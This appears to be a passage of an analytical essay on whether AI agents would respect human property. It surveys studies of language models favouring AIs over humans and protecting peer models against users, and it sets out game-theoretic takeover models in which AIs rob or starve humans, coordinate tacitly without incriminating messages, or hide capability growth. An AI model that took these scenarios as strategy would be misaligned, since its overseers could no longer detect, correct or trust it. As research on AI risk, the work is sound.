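Researchers have measured whether today's language models favour other AIs over people, although these models have no property to defend. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product a client should choose. They did not tell the models who had written which. In the published version of the study, the models chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Laurito and colleagues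 call this implicit discrimination against humans. They are more cautious about a similar test with scientific abstracts, because human judges also tended to prefer the ones GPT-4 had written.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 choices behind the published results to see whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. The difference was about 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data could rule out a preference much above 4 points. Models therefore seem to favour machine-written text in general, and a division between machines and humans is the one that should worry humans most. However, the preference is for a style, so a person who asks a model to write the advertisement benefits just as much.

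AI agents may also divide along narrower lines, such as by model. Models that screen job applicants may prefer résumés written by the same model, according to the University of Maryland (2026).

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested group membership more directly. They sorted 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent divide points between other participants. The agents favoured their own group. When the experimenters told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared, but it could return when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans. Models may thus have learned to treat people fairly, but only when they recognise them as people. An AI agent might not know that humans own the company or fund it trades with, or might find it convenient to doubt this.

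Models' statements about such matters are a poor guide to their choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that eight models from mid-2024 all rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the same models saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one of the two, they chose the algorithm more often, as much as 70% of the time in one task, although the human was the better predictor in half of the trials. These bets were judgements about accuracy, not about whose interests count. *Utility Engineering* (2025) studied whose interests count for GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, and inferred from its choices that it valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that every model tested acted to protect another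 model against its user's wishes.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for the argument from precedent, which tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The group name alone produced strong favouritism when the agent could not keep any points itself, typically a gap of about 6 points, but the gap fell to about 2 when it could. Wang and colleagues' agents also divided points only among others, so their favouritism might also shrink if they had to give something up to favour their group.

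Experience affected favouritism more than group names did. When agents could keep points, watching each group favour itself for ten rounds increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers with the same group name. When Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which everybody shared equally, favouritism almost vanished. When the invented history showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen models favoured the other group too.

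Even models that seemed impartial split points differently depending on the history they saw. When the history came from the groups' own choices, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. When it saw an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. The gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was smaller, at 0.8 points.

As Grace expected, these agents treat past behaviour as a precedent, but they apply it along the group lines they have observed. The results suggest that an agent that had watched AIs take from humans would be more likely to take from other humans, including ones it had never met. Nothing in the results suggests that it would start to take from AIs. This is an extrapolation, because Chen's agents shared gifts and could not take from anyone, and none of the groups was human. Individual behaviour can also outweigh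 group membership, since the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured an outsider who had been generous to them over a stingy member of their own group.

A single act, such as one member sharing a prize with its group, had little effect on how Chen's agents treated the group as a whole. Chen concludes that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour, while one act changes only an individual's reputation. If AI agents reason this way, a first robbery of humans might frighten the strong less than Hanson and Grace assumed, and a long record of respecting human property would matter more than any single declaration.

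### Settling on a line without discussing it

Grace's plotters run a risk because they have to talk to one another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than twenty models coordinate without talking, for instance by choosing the same answer from a list. The models often did as well as people or better, but they did worse when the obvious answer depended on local culture. Models from the same family coordinated especially well. More reasoning didn't help, and one model wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list.

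Groups of models also develop conventions through repeated contact. In the naming game, two agents meet at random and each proposes a name. In a version with language models, both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared several models with a classical simulation of simple agents, which needs a median of 2,076 meetings to agree. Every model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses simulations of much larger populations, based on the models' measured choices. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same name.

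The models may agree so readily because they learned similar things in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, against the claim that such conventions emerge from the interaction. For human safety, why the models agree matters less than the fact that they do. If similar training leads AI agents to notice the same dividing line, they can all act on it without sending any incriminating messages. The line between machines and people would be familiar to them, because human writing is full of stories that set the two against each other.

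Established conventions can still change. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), in which the experimenters respond to Barrie and Törnberg's criticism, reports that small committed minorities could overturn a name that everyone else already used. A few AI agents that consistently ignored human property might likewise undermine a convention of respecting it, and a few that consistently respected it might restore the convention. Restoring it would probably be harder, because an agent that starts to respect human property gives up its share of the spoils, whereas an agent that adopts a new name gives up nothing once the others have adopted it.

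## What weaker parties can offer, withhold or escape

A strong agent may leave a weaker party alone because it fears becoming the next victim, or because it needs that party to hold off a rival. It may also want something from the weaker party that it would lose by attacking. Three models from law and economics address when this last motive is enough to restrain the strong. All three assume that the weaker party does useful work. Hanson's retirees don't, so it matters how much of each model still applies when humans own property but their labour is worthless.

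### From mutual attack to repeated trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that is roughly as capable as people and misaligned (its goals differ from its owner's). The owner loses whatever resources the AI uses for those goals, so the owner has reason to delete or retrain it, and courts and police would support the owner. The AI can foresee this and has reason to disable humans first. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

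In the table, an attack is an attempt to permanently disable the other side. Each cell gives the AI's payoff and then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. By attacking, the AI gets 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack too, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

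Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the right forces humans who exploit an obedient AI to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI now prefers obeying to attacking, and humans still prefer exploiting it, which gives them 3,500, to ignoring it. But these preferences hold only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If one-sided attacks are a little more destructive and leave only 3,999, no division works. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, since everything it gives the AI comes out of their share.

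Contracts can make both sides better off. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine for a company in return for computing time. Each side can do its part or cheat.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One performs, one cheats | 0 for the performer, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A contract lets the victim sue for damages, which makes keeping the agreement the better choice. AIs would therefore need the right to make contracts. They would also need the rights to own property and to sue over deliberate harm. Otherwise, others could seize their earnings, and a human could threaten to harm them unless they accepted an offer.

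A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts instead. In their game, an attack yields at most 5,000 and ends play, while trade yields each side 3 per round for as long as it continues. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more from trade than an attack could yield.

That figure ignores discounting, which can make even endless trade insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more rounds were necessary. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. That is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 if the two sides trade daily, which is not very demanding, but 0.993 if they trade monthly. The peace therefore depends on how much they trade per year as well as on how long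 the trade lasts.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since neither side wants to keep trading with a partner that is about to attack. Suppose each side must choose once between attacking and trading forever, and that trading forever is worth V. Trading is the better choice if the probability that the other side will also trade is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). Each side must therefore be 99.9% sure that the other will trade when V is 5,001, but only about 17% sure when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could keep all the proceeds of the AIs' work at that point, so sharing them would be good evidence that humans meant to go on trading.

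The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. If ten AI blocs shared the trade equally, each would earn 0.3 per round and would need 16,667 rounds to earn the 5,000 that one bloc could seize by attacking alone. A single bloc is therefore more tempted to attack than AIs as a whole would be. But if one attacked, the other nine would lose their trade and get nothing from the seizure, so they have a reason to defend humans. The two large buyers in the boycott model had no such reason to defend the small one.

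Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither side could do all of the other's work better and more cheaply.

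### How long human work stays worth buying

Humans could sell computers to AIs that make better use of them, but trade in resources alone would end once everything belonged to whoever valued it most. Salib and Goldstein concede that the peace would then depend on human labour. If that labour had no value to AIs, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize what humans own.

They think human labor could keep its value even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the task.

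An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, it may hire people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to control robots. If energy is scarce, people are a burden, because they need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less. Its best option would then be to take over the power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If Betty needed at least $600 an hour to live, Alice would do the return herself.

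The argument also fails for an AI so powerful that it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing itself. Rights could even help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They accept that rights would make the eventual conflict worse if a moderately powerful AI used them to become overwhelmingly powerful.

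In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi criticises Salib and Goldstein's proposal for assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour, and relies instead on the precedent that robbing humans would set. This assumption is the weakest point of the trade argument, though Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the problem. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might still buy human labour because they simply prefer to have humans do certain tasks.

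### Punishment, flight, taxation and payment in advance

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that is far more capable than any human and cares nothing for people, but wants the zinc they own. The model has four versions, and humans' position gets weaker from each version to the next.

In the first version, humans can still punish theft. The AI gains most by stealing with impunity, less by buying the zinc, and least by stealing if humans punish it, so it buys if it expects punishment. Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Suppose they would lose 5 by tolerating it. The AI buys if they would lose 3 by punishing it, but steals if they would lose 7.

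Next, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each of which controls its own area. If it takes everything, humans move part of their productive capacity to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by taking only some of what they produce. Suppose it gets S in the period when it takes everything and s in each later period, or T in every period if it shows restraint. Restraint is worth T/(1 − δ) and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so restraint is at least as good when

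δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI holds back if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Humans' threat to leave works only if a rival AI takes less, so it fails if the AIs collude.

In the third version, humans cannot leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an interest in what the country produces. People who lose everything this year have little reason to produce much next year, so a patient ruler taxes them instead of taking everything. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now what the AI can take from people who have largely stopped producing. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But if it expects a rival to displace it next year, it has little reason to care about later output, however long it could otherwise run.

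In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing no more than they need to live on, which makes robbing them pointless. The AI can then ignore them, for a payoff of I, or pay them in advance to produce zinc, for a payoff of E on delivery. If a payoff on delivery is worth a fraction β of the same payoff today, the AI pays in advance when β is at least I/E, which is 0.5 if I = 4 and E = 8. Thompson adapts this from a model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Unlike a boycott, producing less needs no coordination, because anyone who expects to lose a surplus has their own reason not to produce one.

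The game ends on delivery, so the AI cannot take back its payment. A real AI might try to, so humans would be wise to ask for things they can consume or learn, such as medicine or a vaccine formula. The AI in the game also cannot punish people for refusing to work. If it could, withholding labour would be much harder.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, humans have no way to leave, and the AI is impatient. The better outcomes differ greatly, however, and in the second and third versions the AI never pays for anything.

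### Why an elite may accept the same punishments as everyone else

A ruler may gain by limiting its own power. Thompson suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that humans produce more. *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a more far-reaching step, in which an elite makes itself liable to the same punishments as everyone else.

The model divides society into an elite and commoners. In every period, each person decides how much effort to put into things that benefit everyone, such as production or defence. Anyone who does less than their share loses the benefit of other people's effort from then on. Commoners who do too little also receive a punishment of g, while members of the elite receive only ρg. The elite is above the law when ρ is 0, and everyone is equal before it when ρ is 1. If everyone's effort gives each person a benefit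 of B per period, commoners can be expected to contribute up to δB + g, and the elite up to δB + ρg.

An elite above the law can live comfortably off the commoners' effort. But if its members worked harder, B would rise and commoners would have more to lose by slacking, so they would work harder too. The elite as a group may therefore want its members to work harder, even though each would rather leave the extra work to the others. The elite can make sure they all contribute by accepting punishment for slacking.

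Suppose the elite makes up a share α of the population, and one more unit of effort produces f′E if a member of the elite supplies it and f′N if a commoner does. The elite gains by binding itself to more effort than its members would otherwise supply if

αf′E + δ(1 − α)f′N > 1.

The first term is the direct benefit of the elite's extra effort, and the second reflects the commoners' response. For example, let α = 0.2, f′E = 2, f′N = 1 and δ = 0.9. The sum is 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12, which is above 1, so the elite gains. If every member of the elite works one unit harder, each person's benefit rises by 0.4. Commoners respond with 0.36 more effort, which adds 0.288 to everyone's benefit and leads commoners to work harder still. As long as these values hold, each member of the elite eventually gets back about 1.43 for one unit of effort. Without the commoners' response, each member would get back only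 0.4, and the elite would prefer to keep its privileges.

If the sum is still at least 1 when the elite faces full punishment, the elite chooses full equality and works as hard as everyone else. Otherwise, it may choose partial equality or none. Commoners are better off under full or partial equality than under an elite that is above the law.

Equality becomes more likely when the elite has less power to coerce, because an elite that can punish harshly already makes commoners work hard and gains less by encouraging them in other ways. Equality also becomes more likely when commoners have more political power or when extra effort becomes more valuable, for instance because of a foreign threat. General prosperity does not have the same effect, because it also makes the elite's privileges more enjoyable. A larger elite makes equality more likely too, if elite and commoner effort are equally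 productive. The first result is the most worrying for humans among AI agents. AI agents that could watch and punish people more effectively than any past ruler would have less reason to accept equality with humans.

The model also assumes a state that is not a player, has no interests of its own and punishes people without any loss to itself. AI agents would have to create such a state. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave open how an elite could give up control of force in a way that lasts. Among AI agents with no common superior, the elite would have to punish its own members, so the problem of getting enforcers to act together would return.

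### If human labour adds nothing

Suppose humans own land and capital, but AI agents can do all work better without them. Humans could still rent out their land, but the AIs might seize it instead, because land, unlike labour, is just as useful after its owner has gone. If an AI pays a rent of r per year and could seize the land at a one-off cost of K, it will keep paying only if r/(1 − δ) is no more than K, where δ is the AI's discount factor. With K = 100, humans can charge up to 5 a year if δ is 0.95, but only 1 if it is 0.99. Owners are therefore at greater risk from a more patient AI, because it places more value on avoiding future rent, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects workers.

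Thompson's condition for taxation fails for the same reason. According to a footnote in the paper, humans remain worth taxing because of their comparative advantage. Without that advantage, s becomes what an AI earns by running the property itself, rather than the little it can take from discouraged workers. The table keeps S = 10 and T = 6.

| The AI's income per period after taking everything | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes instead |
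|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | None |

However patient an AI is, it would take everything from people once it could earn as much from their property without their work as it could by taxing them. Thompson's list of three failures is therefore incomplete.

Flight also becomes much less useful. After a robbery, workers can still take their skills to a rival, but owners have nothing left to take. Owners could move beforehand if they saw the robbery coming and their wealth was portable, which land is not. Payment in advance fails completely, because humans have no future output to withhold. The threat of punishment can still work, because it depends on how much harm humans can do to the AI and how much they would harm themselves in the process.

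Acemoglu and Wolitzky rule out worthless labour by assuming that commoners' first units of effort produce more than enough to make up for the effort. If commoners' labour were worthless, f′N would be zero and the condition would reduce to αf′E > 1. An elite that made up a fifth of the population would then bind itself only if its own extra effort produced more than five times what would make up for that effort. AI agents might meet that condition and establish a strict law among themselves. Humans would share in benefits that nobody could keep from them, such as clean air or the absence of war, but the AI agents would have no reason to include them in anything else.

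The result is worse if the elite's effort consists of not robbing commoners, an interpretation Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention in a footnote. The elite's only reward for restraint is then the extra work that commoners do in response. If that work is worthless, the elite has no reason to show restraint.

Humans could still make AIs lose resources by attacking. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects to end up with 40%, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Such losses can also deter an attack on a much weaker party. If humans had only a 1% chance of winning, AIs could expect to end up with 79% of everything, so they would not attack if they already owned 90%. If the odds were the same but the war destroyed only 1% of resources, they could expect 98% and would attack.

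Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would harm AIs far more than humans, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. If there were many AI agents, the threat would also give bystanders a reason to stop an attacker, because they would suffer the damage without sharing the spoils. But all the agents would have a reason to dismantle the system first, and a false alarm could be disastrous. A party that can maintain such a threat against much more capable opponents is also not as weak as Hanson's retirees.

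### Kept alive or protected by law

An AI that taxes humans has a reason to keep them productive, which is different from obeying a law that protects them. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 50% brings in the most, 25 units, and leaves people with another 25. If the AI found a way to keep them working at higher tax rates, for instance by punishing idleness, it would take more. This would break no rule, because none limited how much it could take. Thompson notes that slavery fits this version of the model. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they increased what the owner could extract.

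Under a rule of law, the limit would hold even when the AI would gain by exceeding it, because other agents would punish the breach. The difference is clearest for people who can no longer work. An AI interested only in output has no reason to feed them, and it can take their savings without reducing anyone's harvest this year. But a law that protects property covers them as fully as workers.

Equality before the law, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky model it, would not necessarily help weaker parties. In their model, elites and commoners face the same punishments for contributing too little, and all commoners are equally able to contribute. If someone were unable to contribute, they would face the same punishment as someone who refused.

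Contract and property rights come closer to what retirees need, since people keep them after they stop working. If AIs robbed retired people, those still working would expect to lose their own retirement savings later, so their wages would be worth less to them. AIs that needed human labour would then have to pay more for it. This gives them a reason to respect the savings of people who have nothing left to sell, but only until the last workers retire.

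## How rapid changes in capability break the peace

Boycotts, precedent and trade all restrain an agent because it would later lose more than it could take today. The models of these restraints mostly assume that the balance of strength stays the same. If one agent grows much faster than the rest, that later loss may disappear. The others can foresee this and may attack while they are still strong enough to win.

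### Why a growing agent's promises fail

The political scientist Robert Powell analysed how rapid changes in capability can break the peace in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006). Fighting destroys resources, so there is always a way to divide them that both sides would prefer to a fight. The two sides may fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, but Powell shows that they can also fail when they judge both correctly.

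Suppose a declining agent is still strong enough to win a great deal by force. The rising agent would like to buy it off, but one period's output may not be enough, so the payments would have to continue for several periods. By then, the rising agent will be strong enough to stop paying. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help both sides fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later.

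Let B be the value today of all present and future output, with output of 1 per period. Let M_D(t) and M_R(t) be what the declining and the rising agent could each expect to win by fighting in period t. The rising agent can hand over at most 1 today. From the next period on, it will never settle for less than it could win by force, so it can credibly leave the other agent at most B − M_R(t + 1). The declining agent therefore fights if

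M_D(t) > 1 + δ[B − M_R(t + 1)].

Since B = 1 + δB, this is the same as

δM_R(t + 1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].

Powell calls this the inefficiency condition. The left side is the power shift, measured by how much more the rising agent could win by fighting one period later. The right side is the surplus the two agents save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, no peaceful division can satisfy both agents. The condition never holds in a game that repeats unchanged, which is why it did not arise for Weingast's citizens or the boycotting buyers. Powell notes that the condition extends easily to more than two players.

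The same mechanism appears in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one that Powell reviews, a briefly weak government cannot buy off rebels because it will probably be strong again next year and stop paying. In another, a party that expects to lose power protects its policies with rigid procedures that its successors cannot easily undo. Similarly, an AI agent that expected others to overtake it might use its remaining influence to rewrite the law in its own favour, without attacking anyone.

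### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Powell. Two agents share an output of 1 per period with a discount factor of 0.9, so B is 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight destroys 20% of all present and future output, leaving a prize worth 8. The declining agent's chance of winning is 0.7 now and will fall to 0.3.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to the declining agent and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the rising one. Once the shift is complete, fighting would be worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to the rising agent.

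If the fall takes one period, the most the rising agent can credibly offer for peace is everything today and 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 from tomorrow. This offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so the declining agent attacks. Powell's condition gives the same answer, because the shift, 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64, exceeds the surplus of 2. Fighting leaves both agents worse off than a binding deal could. If the rising agent could commit to a deal worth 5.6 to the other, it would keep 4.4 instead of the 2.4 it expects from fighting.

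Now suppose the declining agent's chance of winning falls in two equal steps, from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. After the first step, the rising agent could win 0.5 × 8 = 4 by fighting, but it does better by waiting a period to win 5.6, which is worth 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.04 even if it receives nothing in the meantime. The most it can credibly leave the declining agent from that period on is therefore 10 − 5.04 = 4.96. This makes the best peace worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.96 = 5.46 to the declining agent today, which is less than the 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 it could win by attacking now. It therefore attacks, although neither step is larger than the surplus. Powell's condition is sufficient for a fight but not necessary.

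With four equal steps, the rising agent would reach full strength three periods after the first step. Waiting is then worth only 0.9³ × 5.6 = 4.08, and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4.08) = 6.33.

| Periods the fall takes | What the rising agent can secure from tomorrow | Best peace for the declining agent | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 5.04 | 5.46 | 5.60 |
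| 3 | 4.54 | 5.92 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 6.33 | 5.60 |

A fall over one or two periods leaves no room for a deal. A fall over four leaves ample room, but the agents may still not reach one. After the shift, the declining agent could win only 2.4 by fighting, and a rising agent that bargained hard enough could limit it to that amount. If the declining agent expected this, it would value peace at 3.44 from four periods of full output plus 0.66 × 2.4 from everything after, or about 5.0, and it would attack.

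### Slow shifts

The more patient the agents are, the more slowly capabilities must shift to keep the peace. If a period is a year, the fall in the example has to take at least three years at a discount factor of 0.9, but about 24 years at 0.99. A very patient agent would therefore still attack if it faced a loss of two percentage points a year for twenty years. A patient rising agent loses little by waiting, so the declining agent cannot expect much from it in the meantime. Patience helped to sustain the trigger strategy and the boycott, but here it makes peace harder to keep. This is a problem if Thompson is right that a superintelligent AI would be patient.

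Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Two equal agents may have to keep spending on defence indefinitely to deter each other. Suppose total output is 1 per period, and each agent receives half and spends g of it on defence. Peace is then worth 0.5 − g per period to each. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning all the output that remains. If the fight destroys 20% of output and the winner no longer needs any defence, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period. Each agent therefore prefers to fight once g is more than 0.1, a fifth of its income. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. AI agents that had to guard every data centre against constant attack could face the same choice.

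### The less a fight destroys, the greater the danger

A power shift can also result from the agents' own choices. If striking first is an advantage, an agent that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. An agent that hands over chips to keep the peace makes its rival stronger and may face further demands. Powell shows that the same mechanism can lead to war in either situation.

If agents are very patient and a fight destroys a share d of everything, peace is in danger when the chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is the same whether the shift comes from growth, from losing the first strike or from a single concession.

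| Share of everything a fight destroys | Change in the chance of winning that endangers peace |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 33% | 50 percentage points |
| 50% or more | None is large enough |

AI agents are a worrying case because a fight could remove one of them and leave the software and chips it owned intact. If one agent could break into another's data centres, delete it and use the chips the next day, the fight would destroy very little, so even a small shift in capability could start it. A conventional war over the same data centres would destroy much of what the winner wanted.

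Chips are less dangerous when an agent can hand them over a few at a time. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, concessions that each shift power only slightly never lead to war, because the rising side always keeps its demands small enough that the other side would rather give in than fight. Peace breaks down if a single concession shifts power sharply, as control of a mountain pass might. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the only factory that makes the most advanced chips.

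### Why a large shift need not lead to war

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) argues that a large, rapid shift in power is necessary for the commitment problem to cause war, but not sufficient. Powell treats war as a single lottery that one side wins outright, but the paper points out that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory for either side. If the commitment problem caused those wars, something must have solved it before one side was destroyed.

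In the model, war is therefore a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each. A surprise attack gives the attacker an advantage in every battle, but if the victim could credibly threaten to fight on for a long time, attacking would not be worthwhile and peace would hold. However, both sides want to stop as soon as they can, so neither believes the other's threat of a long war.

In one numerical example, two sides have 30 units each and dispute a prize of 12. Each battle uses up 1 unit per side and has an 18% chance of making one side collapse. After twelve battles they make peace, because too little is left to make a surprise attack tempting to either. Each ends up with 24 units, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start. The chance that neither side collapses in twelve battles is only about 9%.

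AI agents could reduce the danger by preparing a response that an attacker could not talk them out of, if they found a way to make it credible. But the peace that Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe is an armed one that depends on each side's ability to punish the other, so it doesn't protect parties that lack this ability.

### Growth that breaks no law

An agent can become dominant without cheating or robbing anyone. Enforcers who punish only breaches then have no reason to act until it is too late, and if they attack earlier, they break the law themselves. A law that limited how powerful any agent could become would let the others treat excessive growth as a breach and respond together.

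Each agent might still leave the fighting to the others, as in the six-agent version of Weingast's game. This makes a preventive war less likely but also makes it easier for one agent to outgrow the rest.

Humans are the declining side relative to AI agents as a whole. Suppose humans' chance of winning a conflict falls from 0.7 to 0.01 instead of 0.3, with the other numbers as before. AI agents could eventually win 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so a deal would be possible only if the fall took at least six periods, rather than three. A deal would also give humans most of their share early, because nothing obliges AI agents to leave them more than they could win by force later. After the fall, humans could win only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, or less than 1% of all output. Hanson's retirees, by contrast, need an income that continues long after they have lost the power to defend it.

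### How fast AI capability is moving

Powell doubted that economic growth changes the military balance between states fast enough to cause war in this way. If one country grows by 5% a year and an equal rival by 2%, the first has 50.7% of their combined output after a year. AI companies can diverge much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at 3 to 4 times a year for OpenAI and about 10 times for Anthropic. If one company's revenue grew tenfold and an equal rival's grew 3.5-fold, the first would have 74% of their combined revenue after a year. Revenue buys computing power (compute), though it isn't the same as military power.

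A new model, a more efficient training method or a surge in compute could each shift power between AI agents. A new model can change an agent's abilities on the day it is installed. Compute usually arrives more slowly because somebody has to build and power the data centres, although an agent could rent or seize existing ones. In a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If better algorithms matter this much, rivals that count only one another's chips could miss a large shift in power. Unlike chips, however, ideas can leak or occur to several groups at once.

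A lead on benchmarks can be small and brief. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the end of March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead with a score of about 145, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it sixteen days later with about 147. The gap equaled roughly two months of progress at that rate.

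The gap between two models' benchmark scores does not measure the gap in their power to coerce, because the scores leave out how many chips each model controls, how well it can defend them and whether it could disable a rival. A few points might make no difference in a conflict, or they might separate a model that can break into a data centre from one that can't. Today's models also act under the control of companies and governments, whose power has other sources.

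In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI capabilities were improving faster on three of four measures. The independent evaluator METR then examined Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

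When all agents improve faster, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability, although faster progress does not by itself let one agent pull ahead. A four-month lead is a gap of about 5 points if capability grows by 14 points a year, and about 9 points if it grows twice as fast.

### Hidden capability

In the worked example, both agents know what change is coming. Suppose instead that the declining agent only suspects that its rival is secretly about to make the one-period jump. It now receives 0.6 per period, and peace would be worth 6 to it if nothing changed. After a jump, the rival would leave it only 2.4, so peace would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76. Since fighting now is worth 5.6, the agent attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden jump is above about 12%. An honest rival could offer a larger share to reassure it, but a rival hiding a jump could make the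 same offer for one period.

A rising agent also has good reason to hide its growth, since other agents won't attack to stop a shift in power they haven't noticed. Secrecy can therefore avert a preventive war but still end the rule of law, because the others discover the shift too late to stop it.

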